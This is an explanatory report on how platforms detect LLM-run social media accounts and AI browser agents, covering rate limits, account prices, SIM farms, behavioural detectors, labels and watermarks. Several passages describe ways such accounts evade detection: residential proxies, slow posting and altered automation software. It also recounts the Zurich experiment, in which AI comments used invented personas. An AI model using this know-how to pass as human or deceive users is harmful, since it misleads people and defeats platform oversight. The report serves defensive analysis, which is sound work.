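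Some operators still go to considerable trouble to use commercial models. The Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and had it write criticism of American technology policy, although China has capable models of its own. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. Perhaps it wrote better English, or the staff found it convenient. Operators who open 29 accounts or hide their country to reach a model must see some advantage in it, which a ban temporarily removes. That advantage should shrink as open-weight models improve.

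### Why a platform cannot block the model's traffic

Even if X blocked every connection from OpenAI's network addresses, the 2,000 product replies would still arrive. The model's answer goes first to the operator's computer, and the operator's software then sends it to X from that computer or another one the operator controls. X receives ordinary text, just as it would if a person had typed it.

In the Bangladeshi operation, different software handled the requests to Claude and the uploads to YouTube. One program requested stories from Claude in fixed batches. The operator stored the text online and turned it into audio and video, and a second script queued the finished videos on YouTube well before their publication dates. Blocking Anthropic's addresses at YouTube would have stopped neither the requests nor the uploads.

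One exception is that some AI companies offer agents that open websites from the company's own servers, and a platform can refuse those connections. Another is Grok, X's own model. A watermark in the wording could in principle survive when the text is posted, but only if the supplier had put one there.

### Matching what each side knows

The supplier knows the customer and the platform knows the accounts, so the two could compare records. The most obvious thing to match is the text, as OpenAI did when it searched for the seven Rybar tweets. To do this on a large scale without handing over whole conversations, a supplier could convert each answer into a hash, a short code calculated from the text. The platform would hash its posts in the same way and look for matches.

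An exact hash changes completely when a single character changes. In the "No Bell" case, OpenAI found a published article that differed from ChatGPT's version because somebody had removed the long dashes, which readers often take as a sign of AI writing. Looser comparisons tolerate such edits but produce more accidental matches, especially among short replies. Neither likes nor text from a model the operator runs would ever produce a match.

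A match also doesn't prove that a language model runs the account. The woman from the first section who has a chatbot correct her grammar would match every time she posted. It is more useful to count how many social media accounts publish the answers that one customer received. Her answers would appear on one account, whereas the product replies sent to one customer would appear on the accounts of 200 supposedly unconnected people. An agency that writes openly for 200 shops would produce the same pattern, so somebody would still have to look at the accounts.

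Other identifiers can be more specific than text. For the Malaysian operation, Anthropic listed web domains, server addresses and fake social media accounts. For the French one, it listed a technical identifier that tied about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single operator. A platform can search for these directly. Network addresses are less reliable because thousands of unrelated customers may use the same VPN.

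Matching every customer's answers against social media posts raises a serious privacy objection. Most people whose answers would be included have done nothing wrong, and a social platform would learn from each match which user had consulted a chatbot and for which post. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits the sharing to what is necessary for its purpose. A supplier could justify sharing the details of one suspected network much more easily than hashes of every customer's answers. If companies share suspicions, a person whom one company wrongly identifies as an operator might also lose accounts at several others.

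The companies describe sharing information case by case. Anthropic gives indicators to platforms, other companies and authorities where it considers this appropriate. Suppliers also receive information, as the leads from Meta and OpenAI show. Each of those leads ended in a ban, so sharing can work once someone has a suspect. Anthropic does not say how many social media accounts the platforms removed because of its indicators.

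Counting removals alone would exaggerate the benefit of a supplier's information. When OpenAI examined one group of suspicious X accounts connected to its June 2026 case, X appeared to have already suspended all of them independently. A fair measure would count only the accounts a platform had missed before receiving the supplier's information, and would report how many of those belonged to real people.

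## How far do posting rates, network addresses and device signals go?

A platform that gets no lead from a model supplier still has its own traffic records. These show how often an account acts, which network address and device it uses and, on the website or app, how the user types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Platforms have long found bots with such records, which still expose careless operators. But the oldest signal, volume of activity, is much less useful against accounts that run on an LLM.

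### Why bots used to stand out

The simplest signal is the number of actions per hour. A script that pastes the same advertisement under every post it finds can publish thousands a day, far more than anyone could type. Reddit's tools for spotting possible bots still consider how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

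The gaps between actions can also reveal a program, since a simple script posts at more even intervals than a person does, as in Li's study of Moltbook. Most people stop posting while they sleep, so an account that posts at every hour of the night for a month probably isn't run by one person. It may still be run by several people, such as newsroom staff who work in shifts.

Shared network addresses and devices connect accounts to one another. If the operator of the 200 accounts runs them all from one computer, they share an address, and a single household is unlikely to have that many accounts. The operator can change the address, but the platform may still recognise the computer from its device fingerprint, which combines details from the browser such as screen resolution, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The combination may be rare enough to identify a machine even though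 each detail is common.

Other signals last only milliseconds. People hold each key down for a slightly different time and often press the next key before releasing the last. They move the mouse to a button along a curve, and their fingers drift as they swipe across a phone. A crude script fills in a whole field at once and clicks without moving the pointer.

Spam bots needed volume largely because their messages were poor. Most people who saw a pasted advertisement had no interest in it, so the operator had to post it many times, and spam filters could detect the repeated wording. An LLM can answer a complaint about sore feet by recommending a running shoe, then recommend the same shoe in different words to a beginner training for a race. If one apt reply persuades as many people as a hundred pasted advertisements, the account can post at a human pace. If each of 200 accounts posts ten replies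 a day, it averages one every 96 minutes over a 16-hour day.

### How a rate limit works

The token bucket is a common rate limit. Suppose each account has a bucket that holds up to 20 tokens, and the platform adds one token every six minutes until the bucket is full. Each reply uses one token, and the platform rejects any reply that arrives when the bucket is empty. An account with a full bucket can send 20 replies within a minute, but then has to wait six minutes for each further one. Over *t* hours it can send at most 20 + 10*t* replies, which is 260 on the first day.

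The size of the bucket determines how large a burst of posts the platform tolerates, and the refill rate determines the long-run average posting rate it allows. Someone who comments often during a football match will rarely run out of tokens, but the platform will block about 95% of the replies from a script that tries to send 5,000 a day.

The limit has no effect on the 200 accounts, because each receives 240 tokens a day and uses ten. To restrain them, the platform would have to allow fewer than ten replies a day, which would also restrict many talkative people.

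A platform can also give one bucket to a network address or device, so that all the accounts behind it share the tokens. If the 200 accounts shared a single bucket of this size, 1,740 of their 2,000 replies would fail on the first day. A shared limit can be much more effective, but only if the platform can see that the accounts share an address or device. It also restricts students on the same university network. Both kinds of limit count actions without identifying who or what performed them, so a bot that posts little gets through while a very busy person is blocked.

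### What a reply costs in accounts

A limit can still make automation more expensive, especially if the platform also removes accounts quickly. The cost of accounts per reply is the price of one account divided by the number of replies it sends before the platform removes it:

cost per reply = price of an account ÷ (replies per day × days the account lasts)

Suppose an account costs $1. If it sends ten replies a day for 30 days, it sends 300 replies, and each costs about a third of a cent. If the platform removes the account after three days, each reply costs about three cents. If the platform also limits it to one reply a day, it sends only three replies, at about 33 cents each.

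The dollar figure is an assumption, but part of the real price is public. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of what vendors charge to get a new account past a phone check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the research article on the index, explains that most platforms text a one-time code to people when they register. The vendor supplies a phone number and passes on the code. In the year to July 2025, this cost an average of 10 cents for X and Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn.

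| How long the account lasts and how often it replies | Replies per account | Cost per reply at $1 | Cost per reply at X's average of $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, ten replies a day | 300 | $0.003 | $0.0003 |
| 3 days, ten replies a day | 30 | $0.03 | $0.003 |
| 3 days, one reply a day | 3 | $0.33 | $0.03 |

At the index price, the operator who wants 2,000 replies a day spends about 67 cents a day on accounts in the first case and $67 in the last. Whether the increase deters the operator depends on what each reply earns. An operator who makes ten cents per reply would continue in every case, while one who makes one cent would lose money in the last.

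A working account probably costs more than ten cents, which covers only the phone check for a new account with no followers or history. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If vendors also charged for failures, the index's average of 8 cents for Meta would rise to 38 cents per successful check with the first provider and about 9 cents with the second. The index also leaves out the cost of the model, the network connections and the operator's time.

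The price of verifying an account varies more between countries than between platforms. It averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. At the Japanese price, an account that lasted three days would cost about 16 cents per reply, even at ten replies a day. But an operator can register a Facebook account in a cheap country and use it to discuss another country's politics. A foreign account is conspicuous on WhatsApp and Telegram, which show its phone number. The Cambridge team found that prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but found no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram.

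In practice, a platform can't limit everyone to one reply a day. It can more realistically raise the operator's costs by removing accounts sooner, but first it has to work out which accounts to remove.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

A covert experiment on Reddit shows how long quiet accounts can survive. On the forum r/changemyview, which had 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A team from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments there for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025, to measure whether a language model could change people's minds in a real discussion (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

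The forum's moderators published the researchers' account of their method in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The models wrote the comments. In one version of the experiment, they also received the age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation of the person they were answering, which another model had guessed from that person's posting history. Some accounts claimed identities that made their arguments more persuasive. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

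The researchers said they wrote none of the comments but reviewed each one by hand for harmful content. This is more human review than the definition of an LLM-driven account allows, so the accounts are a borderline case. But readers and Reddit's systems would have seen much the same thing without that review.

The team began with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks, so they could still view the forum but nobody else could see their posts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, Washington Post, 2025) reports the researchers' statement that the remaining 13 averaged about 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the combined daily figure for all 13, because at ten posts a day each they would have reached the moderators' total of about 1,700 comments in about two weeks. Each account therefore posted about once a day, in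 a forum that received about 7,000 posts daily.

The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves in March 2025, in a message to the moderators that was part of their study plan. Neither Reddit nor the forum's users had exposed it before then. The moderators complained to the university's ethics commission, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but initially defended publication because it considered the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. They objected, among other things, that the team had switched from the value-based arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the commission.

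Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Lee said Reddit had not known about the experiment, had since banned all the accounts and was preparing legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish their results.

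Lee also said that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts and would strengthen its detection. He did not say which signals had led to the bans. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that nobody has explained why 13 accounts were not banned.

Removing 21 of 34 accounts is a recall of 62%, which would be respectable for the first two weeks, but Reddit may not have recognised the accounts as automated. The moderators said only that Reddit had removed them for violating its terms of service, and an ordinary spam filter might hide a new account that starts arguing in a large forum. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because it is unclear how many real newcomers Reddit shadow-banned in the same weeks.

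Reddit banned 21 of the accounts but apparently did not find the other 13 through them, although one team controlled all 34. The 13 may have used different network addresses and devices, or Reddit may not have looked for links. Reddit could not have identified them by their posting rate, since many people also comment once a day.

According to the researchers' draft, quoted by Search Engine Journal, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The researchers take this as evidence that AI-generated text is hard to tell from human text. But the forum's rules seem to discourage such accusations, since the moderators had to explain that Rule 3 did not prevent users from discussing the fake accounts under their announcement. Some readers may have been suspicious but said nothing.

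In the experiment, the team posted 1,700 comments from 34 accounts, an average of 50 per account, including the accounts that Reddit caught early. At a dollar per account, each comment would have cost two cents. A company might well pay that to have a persuasive stranger recommend its product.

### Home connections, SIM farms and phone farms

An operator who wants more than 13 accounts has to keep them from visibly sharing a network address, phone number or device. Businesses sell all three, and the police have closed some of the largest sellers.

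A residential proxy relays traffic through somebody's home internet connection. The platform then sees a household's address instead of a data centre's, and 200 accounts can appear to connect from 200 homes. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues measured how much a residential proxy hides. They set up nine test websites with various defences against bots, sent six LLM agents and six older automation tools to them, and analysed 1,383 visits, including some they made by hand.

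OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always connected from the same network, and an address-reputation service classed 88% of its addresses as belonging to data centres. Two other cloud-based agents used residential proxies and appeared on 34 and 35 different networks. The service classed only 1% and 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres. Agents that ran on the researchers' own computers needed no proxy because they used the owner's connection, which had a good reputation. A platform that relied on addresses would therefore detect ChatGPT Agent, which did not hide its network, but miss most of the others.

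Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers a free bot filter that failed for a similar reason. It let through simple programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Fayolle and colleagues think this happened because the programs connected from a university, whose addresses had a good reputation.

Residential proxies are difficult to block because their addresses belong to real households, which often don't know that their connection is for rent. A platform that blocks these addresses locks out the households too. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of a man it accused of running 911 S5, a proxy service that had infected home computers around the world. The department counted more than 19 million IP addresses, about 614,000 of them in the United States. It mainly described financial fraud by the service's customers, but a social media bot could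 have used the same connections.

SIM farms supply phone numbers for registering accounts. They keep thousands of SIM cards in racks of devices called SIM boxes, which receive the verification codes that platforms send. In October 2025, police in several European countries, supported by the EU police agency Europol, closed one such service in Operation SIMCARTEL. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that police arrested seven people and seized about 1,200 SIM boxes operating 40,000 SIM cards, as well as hundreds of thousands of other cards. The authorities estimated that the service had enabled 49 million fake online accounts. According to CyberScoop, it had customers in more than 80 countries.

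If the 40,000 active cards had verified all 49 million accounts, each would have verified more than 1,200 on average. Some of the other seized cards probably verified part of the total, but a high number per card is plausible because a vendor can use one card on hundreds of platforms. This also explains why verification is so cheap. The vendor recovers the cost of the card from popular services and can sell verifications for other services at little extra cost. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, and the Cambridge team suggests using its index to check whether prices rise once the law takes effect.

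A phone farm uses real phones, often mounted in racks, so a platform detects genuine devices instead of one computer imitating many. In June 2017 Thai police arrested three Chinese men who had nearly 500 phones and more than 300,000 SIM cards in a rented house. The men said a company paid them to make products look popular on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. LLMs could not hold a conversation until years later, so such a farm could do little more than inflate numbers. If a model wrote the text, 500 phones sending ten replies each could post 5,000 different replies a day. But phones cost far more than phone numbers, and someone has to house and maintain them, so forcing operators to use separate devices at least raises their costs.

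### Telling an AI agent from a person by its movements

An AI agent can run on a genuine phone or home computer with a clean network address, but it still has to enter text and press buttons. In 2026, several research teams tested whether a website can recognise when an agent is doing this. They studied agents such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, which carry out tasks on ordinary web pages in a browser.

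For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and took part in a forum. They recorded about 1,000 sessions from each agent and 546 from the students. They then trained a program to identify whether a human or a particular agent had produced each session, and measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

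Device fingerprints alone gave an F1 of 0.82. Three of the agents ran in an ordinary browser on the same test computers, so their fingerprints were often identical. Behaviour alone gave 0.9994, and the two together gave a perfect score. The students' mouse pointers travelled across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button. Some agents pasted their text, and those that typed averaged about ten milliseconds or less between keystrokes, far less than the students. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the keyboard shortcut for other systems, a mismatch that a website could detect.

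Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also reached 100% accuracy with a program that distinguished six agents from people and older web crawlers by combining behaviour with network details and the timing of requests. After only three requests, its F1 score was just above 60%.

Detection speed matters on social media because visits can be short. The detector in *FP-Agent* needed about a minute to approach its best score with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Postpone estimates that submitting a finished reply takes about 20 seconds. At that rate, ten replies a day would give a platform more than three minutes of behaviour if it combined an account's visits, but *FP-Agent* did not test this.

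Detectors trained only to separate people from traditional bots can miss AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues tested four such detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser (*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, 2026). Three classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. The fourth caught every session, but the researchers consider its success brittle because it relied on incidental features, such as the absence of scrolling.

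When Choudhary and colleagues trained new detectors with a third category for AI agents, the detectors identified every agent session and labelled no human session as an agent, but they misclassified 0.7% to 1.5% of human sessions as traditional bots. At that rate, a platform that acted on both labels would wrongly flag 7,000 to 15,000 people in every million, many times the 200 accounts it was looking for. The true rate might be lower, because the bots in the test were simulations and some deliberately resembled people. It might be higher, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, a much narrower activity than using a social network.

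### Do the results hold for new or altered agents?

Laboratory scores are hard to apply to a platform, because an operator can use an agent that was missing from the detector's training data. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria did not design their detector to identify such agents, but they checked a related problem by training it on two of the three tasks and testing it on the third. F1 fell as low as 0.63 when the detector used behaviour alone, but never below 0.93 when it also used fingerprints. Part of the drop may come from the detector confusing one agent with another, which would matter less to a platform that only wants to know whether a human is present.

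In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether clicks, scrolls and pauses reveal which of 14 models controls a website visitor already known to be an agent. The best F1 score was 0.96, but it fell almost to chance when they changed the software that connects the model to the browser. Training on both versions of the software raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81.

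The researchers also tested the detector on models it had not been trained on. Most AUC scores were only modestly above 0.60, and one model scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing. Random delays between actions also made the detector less accurate, until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. A platform could retrain its detector too, but it would first need examples that it knew came from the altered agent. These results are about identifying which model is running, so a detector that can no longer do that might still detect that a program is clicking.

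Choudhary and colleagues altered the agent's pointer movements in several ways, including by copying the recorded movements of real people, and their three-category detector still caught all 1,274 altered sessions. The software that controlled the browser failed to produce some of the low-level signals that a physical mouse generates, whatever path the pointer took, so detection did not depend on how human the movements looked. Nor did it require traces of the agent's reasoning, such as long pauses while the model thinks.

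That means the detector still works when a model imitates people more convincingly, but it depends on one type of automation software. The researchers excluded methods that create input outside the browser's automation interface, and expect that detecting those would require a different approach. An operator who used such a method could remove the signal without changing the model.

Commercial defences performed unevenly against the same kinds of agent. In *FP-Agent*, Cloudflare's free tools blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identified itself. In the test by Fayolle and colleagues, two of the six agents got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs, but a combination of network and browser details distinguished all six from people. Modes meant to hide the automation often made an agent easier to recognise, because they changed some browser details without changing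 others to match. However, the human visits in that test came from only two computers, both belonging to the researchers, so the results are weak evidence of how many members of the public would look suspicious.

Social media apps could collect evidence that these experiments lacked. The agents used desktop browsers, while a phone app can record how a finger touches the screen. Platforms also observe each account over time and have examples of accounts they have banned. Their detectors may therefore be better than the published ones, but outsiders have no comparable error rates for them.

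### When nobody is "tapping on the screen"

In February 2026 Bier, X's head of product, announced improved detection of automation. He warned that if "a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting, according to Social Media Today. He can't have meant tapping literally, because people also use X on laptops, so X presumably looks for signs of any kind of human input.

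Unlike a test of writing style, the warning doesn't depend on how well the model writes. It also covers accounts that only like and follow. But human input doesn't prove human control. Postpone's customers would pass a detector of human touch when they press "submit" on posts that its AI tool may have drafted. So would a phone farm worker who tapped "reply" all day under text that a model had written.

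Detectors can also mistake people who use assistive software for AI agents. Someone who cannot use their hands may dictate a post and have software press the button. The website may then receive the text all at once and a click without any mouse movement, much as it would from an AI agent. The students in *FP-Agent* all came from one university, and Choudhary and colleagues used people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Neither experiment shows how often a detector would flag users of speech recognition or other assistive software. There may be so few of these users that errors affecting them barely change the average error rate.

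Scheduled posts are another difficult case. A shopkeeper may write a week's announcements on Sunday evening and have software publish one each morning, so the posting is automated even though a person wrote the text. If the software uses the official API, X can identify it without examining anyone's movements. If it operates the website instead, the shopkeeper's account may look like any other bot.

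An AI agent that someone uses openly for an ordinary purpose may be the hardest case to classify. Suppose a woman asks an agent in her own browser to congratulate a friend on a new job. The agent uses her network address, her computer and her login, so only its movements differ from hers. X could correctly conclude that a program had posted the message and still be wrong to infer that she was running a spam network. Bier said X wanted to support legitimate agents but that doing this properly would take time. He advised people to wait before connecting their bots, or to use the API if it was critical.

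His threat against "associated accounts" makes such a mistake more harmful. The Zurich case suggests that links between accounts are useful against an operator who runs 200 accounts, because finding one could lead to the rest. But a family shares a network address, and a marketing agency may manage dozens of clients' accounts from one office. If X connected accounts by address or device alone, one employee's experiment with an agent could get every client's account suspended. A platform can limit the damage by treating a shared device as a reason to look more closely at the other accounts, and by suspending them only if they show signs of automation themselves.

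## What do self-declared labels and metadata tell a platform?

Someone who has an AI agent congratulate a friend on X could declare that a program posted the message, so that X wouldn't have to guess. People can declare automation on an account's profile, in the requests their software sends, or in data attached to a picture or video. A platform can usually believe such a declaration, because hardly anyone gains by posing as a bot. An account that declares nothing is much harder to interpret, because it may belong to a person who posts by hand, an honest operator who never labelled it, or someone running 200 accounts to recommend a product.

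### Labels on accounts

Platforms differ in who applies the label and in how they treat accounts that lack one.

| Label | Who applies it | What it declares | Accounts that should have it but don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon's bot box | The user | The account may act automatically, or no human may be monitoring it | Depends on the server's rules |
| X's "Automated" label | The person who manages the bot | A program runs the account, and a named human-run account manages it | Break X's rules |
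| Reddit's [App] label | Reddit, after the developer registers the account or Reddit identifies it | The account uses automation | May have to confirm that a person is behind them |
| Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label | The creator | AI generated or substantially created the person shown | Lose recommendations if Instagram detects them |

Mastodon is a network of independently run servers. Its documentation describes the bot box as a "visual indication only", and ticking it just adds an icon to the profile. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?*, a user guide, presents labelling as a matter of politeness. Some servers are stricter. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* requires bots on that server to tick the box, and the server may limit or suspend accounts that break its posting rules. But the bot in the Notre Dame test posted on Mastodon without the label,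 and nobody took action.

X's label also identifies someone responsible for the bot. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the person who manages a bot turns on the label, which publicly links the bot to that person's own account. X also requires the bot's profile to name its operator.

X labels every bot created through its Chat API, and the developer can't opt out. According to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*, such an account displays "Automated by @owner", has no password or login, and can act only through a token. This label is much more reliable than one an operator chooses to add, because X creates it with the account. However, an operator who doesn't want the label can open an ordinary account instead.

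Reddit announced its label for automated accounts on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of the label. "Developer Platform App" marks programs built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other permitted automation. Reddit asked developers to register their existing bots, and said that those who registered by the end of June might qualify for a bounty for moving their bots to its developer platform. Reddit also labels bots it identifies itself, so the scheme does not depend entirely on developers' honesty.

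Instagram's label tells a platform whether a profile features an AI-generated person, not whether an LLM runs the account. A person who writes every caption by hand for an invented fashion model is supposed to use the label. An LLM-run account that comments under a profile photo of a mountain does not need it, because it shows no AI-generated person. TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) notes that the rule also leaves out the many accounts that publish AI-generated material all day without featuring such a person.

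The labels on Mastodon, X and Reddit show that an account is automated, but not whether a language model runs it. Reddit's AutoModerator, which follows fixed rules, and a bot that holds conversations through an LLM could both carry the [App] label. A platform that wants to count its LLM-driven accounts would have to ask operators whether an LLM runs them.

### Identity in each request

A program can also identify itself each time it contacts a website, traditionally through the user agent, a line of text that API requests also carry. The program supplies this text and the website has no way to check it, so any program can claim to be an ordinary browser or a well-known company's agent.

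Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the unverified name with a cryptographic signature. The company behind an agent creates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a known web address. Each time the agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of the request, including the website's address and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

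A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request and that nobody has changed them since. A bot that copied the signature could not use it on another website, because the address would not match, and the expiry time limits its reuse on the same site. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way, so X could recognise it more confidently than from a network address, and without analysing mouse movements.

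The signature does not prove that the agent's purpose is honest or show which customer gave it instructions. A missing signature does not prove whether a person or an agent sent a request, because people's browsers don't sign requests like this, and neither do agents whose operators have chosen not to take part. If X received the 2,000 product replies without signatures, it could not use the missing signatures to distinguish them from replies that people had typed.

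On the AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, a label records its source, its subject and a short value (AT Protocol, *Labels*). Users can also label their own accounts and posts. A label's signature lets anyone verify which moderation service called an account a bot, but the service may still be wrong.

### Provenance data in files

The main standard for pictures and videos comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its metadata is also called Content Credentials. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that an AI image generator can use the standard to attach a signed record of the tool, the author and the editing history. A photographer can also use it to show that a picture is authentic.

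A platform that receives such a file can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the file since. But a screenshot produces a new image without the record, and a platform that doesn't support the standard may strip it when re-encoding an upload. Most genuine photographs also lack Content Credentials, so their absence proves nothing, as with a missing signature on a request.

Plain text normally has no metadata, whether software submits it or someone pastes it from a chatbot, because the model supplier has no file to attach a record to.

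A supplier can instead put a statistical watermark in the wording. A language model builds text from tokens (words or parts of words), choosing each one from many candidates. At each step, the supplier uses a secret key to divide the candidates into two halves and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. In human writing, about 50% of the tokens should come from this favored half. If 28 of the 40 tokens in a product reply do, the reply is suspicious, but about one in 120 human replies of that length would score at least as high by chance. In a text of 400 tokens, the same 70% would be practically impossible by chance.

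A text watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of tokens, so only whoever runs the model can add one. Testing for it requires the key or access to a detector that uses the key. X cannot add a watermark to ChatGPT's text once it has been generated, and an operator who runs an open-weight model has no supplier to add one.

### Who is left without a label

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 50,000 are automated. The operators of 30,000 label them.

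| Group | Accounts | Automated | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Labelled | 30,000 | 30,000 | 100% |
| Unlabelled | 970,000 | 20,000 | 2.1% |

The labels identify 60% of the automated accounts with no false positives, which would be impressive for a detector, but they cover only accounts whose operators don't mind being found. If the 200 product accounts are on this platform, they are all among the 970,000 unlabelled accounts, so the labels' recall for them is zero.

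Labels do reduce the number of accounts a platform has to review. Suppose the platform also has a detector that flags 90% of automated accounts and 1% of human ones. Without labels, it would flag 45,000 automated accounts and 9,500 human ones, and 180 of the 200 product accounts would be among those 54,500. If the platform can set the labelled bots aside, it flags 18,000 automated accounts and 9,500 human ones, so reviewers have 27,500 accounts to examine, about half as many, and the same 180 are among them. The number of people wrongly flagged stays the same, because the labels don't help the detector distinguish people from unlabelled bots.

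Greater compliance would leave fewer unlabelled automated accounts to find. If operators labelled 49,000 of the 50,000 automated accounts, only about 0.1% of the unlabelled accounts would be automated, but these would still include the 200 deceptive ones. A platform could therefore report a labelling rate of 98% without having found any deceptive accounts. It would also need to monitor labelled accounts, since a spammer might accept the label if that meant avoiding further scrutiny.

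### How often AI content carries a label

The share of automated accounts that carry a label is hard to measure because nobody outside a platform knows how many have no label. The main audits have instead examined AI-generated pictures and videos, which auditors can make themselves or try to recognise.

In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a test of 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

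Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, in March 2026, with better but still poor results. The auditor posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Some of these failures began before the upload. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai service, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. It uses a different metadata field, which Instagram can read. But IPTC, the standards body responsible for that field, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise some of these images. A picture could therefore appear without a label even when its metadata accurately described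 its origin.

A platform may have data about a post's origin even if it shows no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. They could use it to look for suspicious accounts, for example. The audits measured what platforms showed to users, so they may have missed this internal use.

Indicator tested whether platforms label known AI material themselves. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied labelling that creators are expected to do. In June 2025 its researchers looked at the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the AI-generated content they found on TikTok had a label. On Instagram they found only 13 AI-generated posts, of which three (23%) had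 a label. Instagram's website did not show the label, and its app often hid it behind a second click.

Their next investigation, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to LLM-driven accounts. It followed 354 TikTok accounts that used generative AI to mass-produce posts with minimal human intervention. The accounts published 43,798 posts from 13 August to 13 September 2025. Of the 25,150 posts for which the researchers break down the labels, 55.4% had none. Creators had used TikTok's label on 30.3% and mentioned AI in the description of another 11.7%. TikTok had added its own label to only 1.4%. According to the researchers' interpretation of a hidden data field, TikTok had wrongly marked another 1.2% as not AI-generated.

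About 10% of creators labelled every post, 30% labelled none, and the remaining 60% labelled some. This inconsistency suggests that carelessness explains part of the gap. TikTok could narrow it by checking the unlabelled videos of accounts that usually label, such as the other ten from an account that labelled 40 of its last 50. The researchers found the accounts through a personalised feed that favoured certain kinds of content, so the percentages may not hold for TikTok as a whole.

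Labels seem to be rarer where deception is more likely. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. Professional fact-checkers examined samples of 500 posts per platform and country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated posts that were false or misleading carried a visible label. Some of these posts showed AI-generated avatars posing as medical professionals.

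That is well below the roughly 45% that AI Forensics found for TikTok. The gap may arise because people with something to hide label less, but it may also arise because the two investigations covered different platforms and chose posts in different ways. In both, the researchers could count only the AI content they recognised, so the totals may leave out the most convincing fakes, which are probably also unlabelled.

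### What an operator gains by hiding

When Instagram introduced its optional "AI creator" label in May 2026, it said the label would not affect how it recommended a profile, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Creators therefore had little reason to use it. On 31 August, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of AI personas that did not use it (Clarke, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*).

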